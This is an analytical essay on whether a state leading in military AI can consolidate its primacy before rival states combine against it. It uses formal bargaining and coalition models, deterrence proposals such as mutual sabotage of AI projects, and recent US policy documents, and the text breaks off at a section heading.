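# Military AI primacy and counter-coalitions: can a leading state secure its lead before rivals combine against it?

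## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A strategy of state AI primacy is a plan by one government to stay clearly ahead of every other in artificial intelligence and to turn that lead into military and political power. Primacy means that one state is clearly stronger than any other but can still be challenged. The United States held it after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Some advocates of AI primacy also want consolidation, which means turning a temporary lead into one that rivals can no longer undo, alone or together. The Chinese state of Qin consolidated its lead within its own region in 221 BC by conquering the last of its six rivals, although revolts at home brought the dynasty down about fifteen years later.

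Other states usually try to prevent such an outcome. They may form a counter-coalition, in which two or more states act together to check or weaken the leading state, as Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain did against Napoleon in 1813. The question for this strategy is therefore whether a leader in military AI can consolidate its position before its rivals combine against it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for primacy

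In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for American primacy. His argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in every field. He expected billions of copies of such a system, working around the clock as scientists and engineers, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's historical comparison was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition fought Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. The coalition had a technological lead that he put at twenty to thirty years, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition suffered 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition won with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked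 at night and in dust storms, none of which was exotic technology. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a lead of months might suffice if AI progress became fast enough.

The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can make numbers nearly irrelevant in battle. It is weaker evidence about primacy. The coalition of 1991 fought on the side of the leading state, the United States, which had dozens of partners and a Security Council resolution. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, and the victors left Saddam Hussein's government in power.

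Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to repeating that victory against a great power. A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, such as the missiles aboard American submarines on patrol. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could defeat even these, with sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and so many interceptors that few missiles would get through. Much of his case depends on these weapons, which nobody had built when he wrote.

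*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places Aschenbrenner's view in a wider "dominance doctrine" and reconstructs its steps. In this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next, so any gap between the leader and its followers widens. The leader applies the same systems to weapons, defences and industry. Eventually it can disable its opponents with little loss to itself and force them to stop their own AI programmes. It then has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for a state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. No state has ever had one on a world scale. A government would have one if it could disarm every other nuclear power without suffering retaliation, and could go on doing so.

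The gap that widens in this account is the difference in capability on any given day. A follower six months behind may still reach every milestone six months after the leader, so the leader has to use its advantage before the six months run out. The doctrine also assumes that people can keep control of such systems. Holders of what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" deny this, and holders of the "replacement doctrine" doubt that AI will overturn the military order at all.

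Aschenbrenner wrote that once an American victory was certain, the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would leave their internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on the technology's spread and common safety rules. Such an offer runs into a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep its side later. China would have to give up its own programme first and then rely on the promises of a state it could no longer resist.

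### What the United States says it wants

American officials now use the language of primacy, but not consistently. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Four months later, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States. It promised instead to work with allies against the rise of any dominant adversary, and it listed AI among the fields that will decide the future of military power.

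In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, set "Military AI Dominance" as its goal. In its memorandum to senior commanders, the department describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells them to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

The strongest wording came in June, when Trump undertook in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". "Enduring" comes close to consolidation, but the published provisions deal with faster purchasing, computing facilities, testing, protection against theft and intelligence on foreign AI. None explains how the United States would stop another country from catching up by its own efforts, though the memorandum also provides for a classified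 annex. The wording was milder again by August, when the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) sought "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI.

On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the official term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order announced an "Era of Super Intelligence". Days later, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on a new body under the Director of National Intelligence. These official policy labels could be confused with superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense, but they are not evidence that the government possesses it.

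Together, the documents suggest that Washington wants lasting primacy in AI, but they do not establish that it has a plan for consolidation. That distinction may not reassure rivals, since a cautious government in Beijing would have to prepare for "decisive and enduring" American primacy even if other passages are more modest.

### Three different leads

A country can have the best AI models without having the strongest AI-equipped forces or a decisive strategic advantage, though public debate often treats the three as one thing.

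The usual measure of a lead in AI models is the frontier gap, the time by which one country's best systems trail another's. If an American company releases a model in April and a Chinese company first matches it in October, the gap is six months. Companies rather than governments own most of these models. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, observes that American security agencies run on AI infrastructure that they do not own and could not replicate. After the developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in the same piece how the United States gains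 from depriving itself of a leading company's technology. The government does have alternatives. Eight AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on classified military networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum.

Fielded military power also depends on how fast armed forces put new models to use. As a simplification:

fielded lead = frontier gap + rival's fielding delay − leader's fielding delay

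Suppose the frontier gap is six months, the leader's forces take twelve months to field a new model, and the rival's forces take four. The leader's fielded lead is then minus two months, meaning the rival has equivalent AI in service first, despite its weaker laboratories. If the leader cuts its own delay to one month, its fielded lead becomes nine months. This explains why the Department of War ordered that the newest models reach its forces within 30 days of public release. Drones, munitions and trained crews take longer to produce than a software update, so the formula overstates the position of any state that is quick only with software.

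Even a large lead in fielded military AI is not a decisive strategic advantage if a rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, or if several weaker states together can outproduce the leader.

### Two durations

The strategy's central difficulty is a comparison between two lengths of time. Let *C* be the time that the leader needs for consolidation, counted from the moment it gains its lead. Let *R* be the time that rivals need for an effective response, counted from the same moment. For a coalition, *R* has three parts:

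*R* = time to notice + time to agree + time to act

The strategy succeeds only if *C* is shorter than *R*, or if the rivals choose not to act. Suppose consolidation takes 24 months, and rivals need 6 months to notice the danger, 8 to agree on a response and 12 to carry it out. They finish after 26 months, so the leader narrowly succeeds. If the rivals start preparing 6 months before the lead appears, they finish 20 months after it appears, and the leader fails.

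An early start is plausible because Washington has announced its aim. Rivals may find it harder to learn how strong the leader's systems already are. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that mainly the companies that build new models know what they can do, so even their own governments may be surprised. A single rival can also skip the middle step, because it needs nobody's agreement to speed up its own programme or sabotage the leader's data centres. The first effective response may therefore come from one state acting alone.

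Both durations depend on what the two sides do. Theft of a leading model shrinks the lead and so lengthens *C*, while secrecy lengthens *R*. An open rush for dominance may shorten both, in which case the leader gains only if *C* shortens by more than *R*.

### How other states can respond

Political scientists distinguish several responses to a stronger state:

| Response | What a state does | Example |
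|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Builds up its own capabilities | The Soviet Union developed an atomic bomb and tested it in 1949 |
| External balancing | Allies with others against the stronger state | France and Russia allied against Germany in the 1890s |
| Soft balancing | Obstructs the stronger state by diplomatic, legal or economic means, short of a military alliance | France, Germany and Russia opposed United Nations approval for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 |
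| Bandwagoning | Sides with the stronger state for safety or gain | Italy entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940, as France was collapsing |
| Hedging | Cooperates with the stronger state while building the means to do without it | The United Arab Emirates buys American AI chips and trains its own models |
| Buck-passing | Leaves other states to bear the cost of checking the stronger one | The Soviet Union made a pact with Germany in 1939 and left Britain and France to fight |
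| Preventive action | Sabotages or attacks a rival to stop it from becoming stronger in the future | Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 |

Governments mix these strategies. A state can hedge for years and then balance, or build up its own forces while hoping that a neighbour will do the fighting.

Much of the answer depends on the middle powers, states with significant economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China alone. One is South Korea, whose companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Segal describes middle powers trying to gain an edge in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, to depend less on Washington and Beijing. He doubts they can do this if leading models keep requiring enormous amounts of capital and computing power, and he thinks they might never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.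 Either outcome would weaken each of them as an independent competitor, but a country that makes a component the leader needs would still have leverage.

### Power or illegitimate power

One claim about counter-coalitions is that states will combine against any state strong enough to threaten them, however well it behaves. Another, easily confused with the first, is that states combine against power they regard as illegitimate. Legitimacy is other states' belief that the leader's position and conduct are rightful, which leads them to comply without coercion. For instance, several Western European governments pressed the United States for a military commitment in 1948 and 1949, when it was by far the strongest state in the world.

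The two claims imply different policies. If power alone provokes coalitions, the leader gains little from good conduct and must rely on speed, concealment and divisions among its rivals. If illegitimacy provokes them, restraint and consultation can lengthen *R*, perhaps indefinitely. To tell the claims apart, we need cases in which a state was very strong and widely accepted, or only moderately strong and widely resented. We also need evidence of what other governments thought of the leader before they acted, because inferring illegitimacy from the coalition itself would assume the answer.

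Current American statements on legitimacy conflict. The White House strategy of 2025 endorses respect for other nations' sovereignty and burden-sharing that benefits from "broader legitimacy". The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 declines to uphold "cloud-castle abstractions like the rules-based international order" (quoted in European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If other states' response to American primacy depends on how legitimate they think it is, the Pentagon's statement hurts the United States strategically.

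### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models describe states mathematically as players who bargain, ally or fight. They can prove that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. For example, they can identify conditions under which a state that expects to decline does better by fighting now than by waiting. A proof cannot establish whether those conditions hold for AI.

Statistics on five centuries of alliances show how often, and in what circumstances, states have combined against the strongest state. Nearly all of those leading states rose over decades, and most did so before nuclear weapons existed, so the averages may not apply to a lead that appears within months. Case histories add details that the averages omit, such as the order of events and what officials feared when they made their choices. But the cases are few, and historians write most about the dramatic ones, which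 can make coalitions look more common than they were.

Measurements of the AI gap are the most direct evidence about the technology. But they compare models that outsiders can test, so they provide little information about unreleased systems or what armies have in service. Wargames and experiments can put people in situations that have never occurred, such as a rival's sudden leap to superintelligence, but the participants risk nothing real and the designers' rules shape the result.

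How governments acted in 2025 and 2026 is the only direct evidence of how states respond to a lead in AI. That evidence covers less than two years, and rivals can still contest the lead. A government that appears passive in this period may be bandwagoning (aligning itself with the leader), leaving other states to oppose the leader, or preparing in secret, and its public behaviour can look the same in all three cases.

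## Models of a power shift between two states

A state that sees a rival pulling ahead can accept its own decline or fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. Formal models of war isolate this choice by leaving out everyone except the two states concerned. (Games with three or more states add the question of who sides with whom.)

The models start from the puzzle of why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their chances of winning. If two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of victory, and war costs each $20, then each expects $30 from fighting. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

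*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to agree. One is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, which it has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled the plan.

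The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when the two governments know everything about each other.

### A worked example

In Fearon's model, the rising state (here, the leader) proposes a division of the disputed good in every period, and the declining state (the rival) either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war sets the division in all later periods.

Suppose the good is worth 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, meaning that both states value a benefit next period at 90 percent of the same benefit now. Holding the good forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the rival wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting lowers its payoff by 2, its expected payoff from war is 10*p* − 2.

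At *p* = 0.4, war is worth 2 to the rival. Suppose both states know that *p* will drop to 0.05 next period and stay there. War would then be worth −1.5 to the rival, so it would not fight, and the leader could take everything. The leader can hand over the whole good today, but that is worth only 1, and the rival has no reason to believe a promise to share later. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the rival, less than the 2 it expects from war today, so it fights.

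The result changes if *p* falls by only 0.05 per period. The most that peace can offer is then today's whole good plus 0.9 times the value of the rival's position next period. At the first step this is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, against 2 for war, so the leader can buy peace. It can do so at every later step as well:

| Rival's chance of winning | Value of war to the rival | Most that peace can offer | What the leader has to concede this period |
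|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 2.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After four shrinking payments, the rival's threat to fight is worthless and the leader keeps everything, as it would have after the sudden drop. The payments are worth 2 at the outset, the same as war, so the rival does no better by accepting them than by fighting, while the leader gains dominance without a war.

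The largest peaceful first drop is the one that makes 1 + 0.9(10*p* − 2) equal to 2, which is a drop to about 0.31. Fearon's general condition for a preventive war gives the same answer. Write *p*₁ for the leader's present chance of winning, *p*₂ for its chance from the next period on, *c* for the rival's cost of war and δ for the discount factor. The rival attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

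In the example, the leader starts at 0.6, and the condition holds once its chance will pass about 0.69.

This condition assumes that the rival will still be strong enough to threaten war in later periods. If it will not be, the leader can take the whole good in those periods but no more, so we have to compare war with today's concession. Suppose war costs the rival 3.5 instead of 2. At *p* = 0.4, war is then worth only 0.5 to the rival, less than the 1 it gets if the leader hands over all of today's good. The rival therefore never fights, however far its power is about to fall, although the inequality alone would predict war if *p* were about to drop to 0.05.

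In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, not because it expects a later invasion. His example was 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there, so Germany and Austria could not have relied on the promise. Fearon did not think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

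The example qualifies the advice that a leader in AI should hurry, because a sudden shift in power makes an attack rational for a rival that sees it coming. A slow rise is safer in the model partly because the model fixes the path of *p* in advance, whereas a real rival could use the extra time to rearm or find allies.

### How large a shift is too large

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the result. Each state can secure some payoff by force, and peace creates a surplus because it avoids the destruction of war. Bargaining breaks down when the payoff one state can secure by force grows in a single period by more than that surplus.

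In one version of his model, war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the states are fighting over, and the chance of winning shifts permanently by Δ. If the states care a great deal about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state accepts a drop of up to 25 percentage points in its chance of winning rather than fight. If war would destroy a third, it accepts a drop of up to 50 points. If war would destroy half or more, no drop is large enough to make it fight. This result is the simplest formal reason to expect nuclear weapons to deter preventive wars, provided the weapons would survive long enough for both sides to suffer.

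The declining state tolerates a larger loss of power here than in the worked example, where a drop of 9 points was already the limit. One reason is that the declining state makes the offers in Powell's version and so keeps what the two sides save by not fighting, whereas the leader keeps those savings in Fearon's. Suppose that in the worked example war also reduced the leader's payoff by 2 and the rival could claim the savings from peace. After the drop to 0.05, the leader could get 7.5 by fighting, so the rival would keep 2.5. Peace at the outset would then be worth up to 3.25 to the rival, and it would not attack. The threat from a power shift therefore depends on both the military balance and the bargaining position the weaker state will have afterwards.

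Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. In one, attacking first brings a large advantage, so a state that chooses to negotiate weakens itself by giving its opponent the chance to do so. In the other, the dispute is over something that is itself a source of power. For example, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China would require a concession of this type.

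The same article describes a separate way that the cost of peace can lead to war. A state may be able to deter its opponent indefinitely and still prefer war, because paying for deterrence in every period costs more than trying to remove the threat once. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. He did not start one, but any state that had to match an AI leader's spending without limit would face the same pressure.

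### Disarming an opponent quickly or slowly

The models above take the shift in power as given. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) models a government that chooses how fast to weaken an armed opposition, as governments often do in civil conflicts. In each period, the government offers the opposition a share of the benefits and decides how quickly to consolidate its own power. The opposition can accept the offer and let its own power decline, or fight to disrupt the consolidation.

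In Powell's model, a government with "coercive power", roughly the ability to make fighting less rewarding for its opponent, always tries to disarm the opposition. Whether it does so peacefully depends on "contingent spoils", the gains that begin only after the government has a monopoly on violence, such as the extra trade and investment that come with security. If the spoils are small, the government makes enough concessions to prevent a war and weakens the opposition as fast as it can without provoking one. If they are large, delay postpones large gains, so the government tries to win on the battlefield.

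In *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power*, Powell (2012) applied a related model of consolidation to wars between states as well as civil wars. In the model, factions fight while power is shifting rapidly, partly to hold off a shift that would hurt them.

The trade-off between speed and resistance also applies to states, as does the importance of contingent spoils. Most of the wealth people expect from advanced AI is not contingent in Powell's sense, since the United States could enjoy new medicines and faster growth while China remained armed. The savings from ending an arms race would be contingent, as would the freedom to slow AI development without fear of being overtaken. A leader who valued those gains enough would have a motive to choose confrontation over patient bargaining.

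Much of the rest does not carry over to two states. A government can absorb a defeated militia by offering amnesties, army posts and seats in parliament, but it has no comparable way to absorb China. An opposing state has its own tax base and laboratories, so it can recover its strength. If it also has a second-strike force, the leader may lack coercive power altogether, because better AI would not make a war less destructive for the leader or hopeless for its opponent. The leader also does not fully control the pace of the shift, which depends on private companies and on how quickly the other side copies them.

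### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would act before the United States could build a superintelligence. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

In this account, a rival has two reasons to intervene. If the leader builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival's survival depends on the leader's goodwill. If the leader loses control of it, everyone is in danger. The rival could begin with covert operations that degrade training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. A leader that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues thought MAIM already described the AI superpowers' position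 in 2025. They wanted governments to stabilise it by publishing clear escalation ladders, building data centres away from cities, and letting each other see what happens inside them.

In the bargaining example, sabotage would give the rival an option that costs less than war. This makes the threat more believable, but sabotage is also less decisive. A company can restart a corrupted training run and rebuild a data centre, so the rival would have to keep watching and attacking. It would then face Eisenhower's problem, as the expense of a permanent campaign pushed it towards more decisive action.

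The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a government threatens nuclear retaliation for an attack that everyone will be able to see, whereas it has to carry out a MAIM threat before the danger materialises, based on intelligence about what a private company might achieve. The leading state may also dismiss the warnings as a bluff. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

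*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference between the nuclear standoff and an AI race in a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the fixed cost of attacking. The prize then has to be worth at least

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

before a first strike makes sense. With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize worth about 12. At 50 percent it needs one worth 102. Fear of retaliation therefore does most of the work. In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* drops out of the calculation. A state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, because its competitor may deploy a dangerous system anyway, and no second strike punishes the state that deploys first. MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing punishment.

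In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) saw some promise in mutual deterrence because it would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to speed up while slowing the other down. But they worried that better surveillance and cyber defence could make covert sabotage impossible and leave states with only missile strikes to threaten, a situation they considered dangerously unstable.

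### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions American advocates use to justify a race to superintelligence also give a reason not to race. These advocates assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia also understand it and have good reason to stop an American project before it finishes.

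Katzke and Futerman saw three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of great-power war. Its adversaries might not realise what superintelligence can do, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand it. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely given the size of its data centres and chip factories. Or its adversaries might expect to win the race, in which case the contest is close and an American victory is far from assured.

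They also argued that a decisive advantage would require an abrupt leap in military capability, since other states could keep up with gradual improvements by building their own systems. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. In the bargaining model, an abrupt leap is a cause of war. They thought it would also make people most likely to lose control of the technology, and a system that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower those of the United States. A leader that avoided both war and loss of control would still have to prevent whoever controlled the system from overthrowing democracy at home.

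Katzke and Futerman concluded that governments face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected the others to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would race whatever the others did.

This objection is strong against someone who holds both assumptions firmly, but weaker against a more cynical advocate of racing, who thinks Washington understands superintelligence better than Beijing does and can finish before Beijing works it out. The objection also depends on a state being willing to attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman thought an adversary might believe it could avoid escalation by using only cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. If the adversary were wrong, it would face an immediate nuclear war instead of a possible future defeat.

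### Would a rival attack?

Opinions differ widely on whether competition over advanced AI would lead to war. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applied Fearon's framework to superintelligence and concluded that war was more likely than Delaney had previously thought. Delaney estimated a more than 50 percent chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country with that advantage could break any earlier promise, because by definition nobody could punish it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) listed several reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI, along with circumstances in which they might.

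The simplest doubt is that rivals may not believe in the threat. Rendall and colleagues expected policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Suppose the rival in the worked example thinks its chance of winning will drop to 0.05 with probability *q* and otherwise stay at 0.4. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 1.8(1 − *q*), which is better than war if *q* is below about 44 percent. One reader, replying to Delaney, put the chance of a decisive advantage at under 10 percent because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably defeat a second-strike force. In the example, a government would fight if it agreed with Delaney but not if it agreed with the reader. However, official disbelief is becoming harder to count on now that the White House has proclaimed an "Era of Super Intelligence".

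James Fearon, whose model underlies this debate, is one of the doubters. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear states could protect their forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, better AI for the leader would hardly change *p*.

Rivals may also fail to see when they would have to act. Another reader of Delaney's essay expected superintelligence to look mostly like a benign commercial product, with its military uses emerging slowly. Delaney pointed out that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, and that companies may keep their best models to themselves. If rivals miss that moment, the leader gains time. But ignorance can also lead a rival to attack a harmless project, or both sides to enter a crisis expecting to win.

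Greater openness would not necessarily help. Powell observed that British leaders in the 1930s made concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as they grew more certain. A government that learned exactly how close its rival was to superintelligence might also become more willing to fight. Delaney accepted that transparency could backfire.

A rival that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. In the example, the leader can still prevent an attack by offering concessions if the rival expects its chance of winning to return to 0.4 after no more than five periods of weakness, but not if it expects to wait six. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think that espionage would make any lead brief enough for such a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes the related point that promises of good behaviour may only need to hold until the strategic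 situation changes.

But if the rival can expect to catch up, the leader becomes the declining state. In the rival's last period of weakness, the leader would win a war with probability 0.95. If its losses from war would be below 1.3, it does better by attacking than by letting the rival recover. A short lead may therefore reassure the rival but give the leader a reason to attack, a danger often missing from arguments about preventive attacks on the front-runner.

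Fear of nuclear war is the best reason to expect restraint. In the worked example, the rival accepts any decline if the damage it would suffer from war is 3.5 instead of 2. Rendall and colleagues found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appeared harmless. They cited a 2025 working paper on preventive attack, written by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation. The precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues offered also suggest caution. Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, even though the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and China had none until 1964.

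This restraint has limits. Rendall and colleagues noted that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and thought a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself explosively. They also worried about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war, even if neither side had planned a preventive one.

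Cyberattacks and covert sabotage are much more likely than open war, because they cost less and a government can deny them. Rendall and colleagues considered it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford wrote in April 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work". A leading state should therefore expect a frightened rival to interfere, but cannot assume the interference will decide the outcome.

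### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. The other main variables are the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

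Four outcomes are possible, depending on these values. If both states consider losing control terrible enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear each other more than the technology, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, both states may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible both make a pause easier to sustain.

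This seems to contradict *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the size of the disaster makes no difference to the decision to race. The results differ because a state can make a catastrophe less likely by pausing in the moratorium model, but not by waiting in the other model. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the other side would go ahead alone and how dangerous its system would be. Roussel and colleagues also give their two states no option to attack. Adding one could make a moratorium easier to enforce, since each side could threaten to sabotage the other if it cheated, but it could also lead to war if one side wrongly suspected the other of cheating.

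## Models of coalitions among several states

When there is a third state besides the leader and its rival, the outcome may depend on which side that state takes, and the strongest of the three may end up worst off.

### Three states of unequal strength

In 1956, the American sociologist Theodore Caplow worked out which alliances to expect among three parties of unequal strength. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, sets out Caplow's four assumptions:

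- A stronger party can control a weaker one and will try to.
- Each party would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none.
- The strength of an alliance is the sum of its members' strengths.
- If a stronger party tries to force a weaker one into an alliance that does not benefit it, an opposing alliance will form.

Suppose state A has a strength of 4, B has 3 and C has 2. Any two can defeat the third, since even B and C together have 5 against A's 4. A would welcome either partner, because either alliance would let it dominate both other states. B wants only C as a partner, because it would dominate C but be dominated by A. C would be the weaker partner either way, so it will accept either. Caplow therefore expected C to ally with A or B, but his assumptions did not settle which. In both cases the weakest state is on the winning side, and the strongest is left out if C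 chooses B.

Caplow's predictions change if A grows while the others stand still:

| Strengths of A, B and C | A compared with B and C together | Alliances Caplow expected |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | Weaker | A with C, or B with C |
| 5, 3, 2 | Equal | A with B, or A with C |
| 6, 3, 2 | Stronger | None |

At 5, B and C together can still block A but cannot defeat it, so each does better by siding with A. A small gain by the leader can therefore make rivals that might have combined against it compete to join it instead.

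When three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two can together beat the third, so each has the same power to form a winning pair, but people do not always see this. *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition* (Vinacke, 1963) reports that in earlier experiments with these strengths, the two weaker players regularly allied against the strongest. Vinacke thought they saw themselves as disadvantaged and were also drawn to an alliance of the weak because it seemed fair. If governments reason similarly, a leader in AI could provoke a coalition by looking dominant, even if its lead gave it little extra power.

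### When a system of states preserves its members

In Caplow's model, losers come under another player's control but are not eliminated. Because a state that loses a war may disappear, other states have more to consider before helping to defeat it.

In a 1989 book on the balance of power, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define two kinds of stability. A system of states has system stability if no state faces losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. Resource stability failed when Poland's neighbours took part of its territory in 1772, and system stability failed when they abolished the Polish state in 1795.

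In the basic form of these models, any state or coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the rest. A state's safety then depends on whether others need it as an ally. Suppose four states hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the total. The second and third together hold more than the leader but only 50 percent of the total, so they need the smallest state to defeat the leader and have a reason to protect it. If the shares are 40, 30, 29 and 1, no coalition needs the smallest state to win, so the others can divide its resources among themselves without losing a useful ally.

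Shale Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, found that this protection can extend further. A minimum winning coalition is one that would stop winning if any member left. If a country is safe only when its own help could decide the outcome against every possible attacker, the members of minimum winning coalitions lose nothing. On the traditional and less demanding view, it is enough that some group of states could deter each attacker, and countries outside these coalitions then lose nothing either.

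Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, modelled states with no world government to enforce their agreements and found conditions under which a balance of power still protects every state. They compared this world to the frictionless planes of elementary physics, and their result does not show that real states can count on such protection.

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, found that systems of two to five states can be stable and that, in one well-defined sense, three is the most stable number. Some distributions of power lead to peace as well as stability, and the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal. Other states can therefore survive alongside a leading state, provided it is not too far ahead.

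Wagner also found that a system can become less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements. If two of three states could bind themselves to divide the third and then leave each other alone, nothing would save the third. Without such an agreement, the two states' distrust of each other protects the third. Wagner suggested that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany might be an example.

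In Wagner's game, a state attacked by two others can resist one and leave the other unopposed. The unopposed attacker then grows until it becomes a threat to its partner. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the other states need to redirect theirs. Similar delays would make a rapid gain in AI dangerous, because other governments might still have their forces and budgets directed at another rival when the leader overtook them.

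### Half the resources, and buying safety

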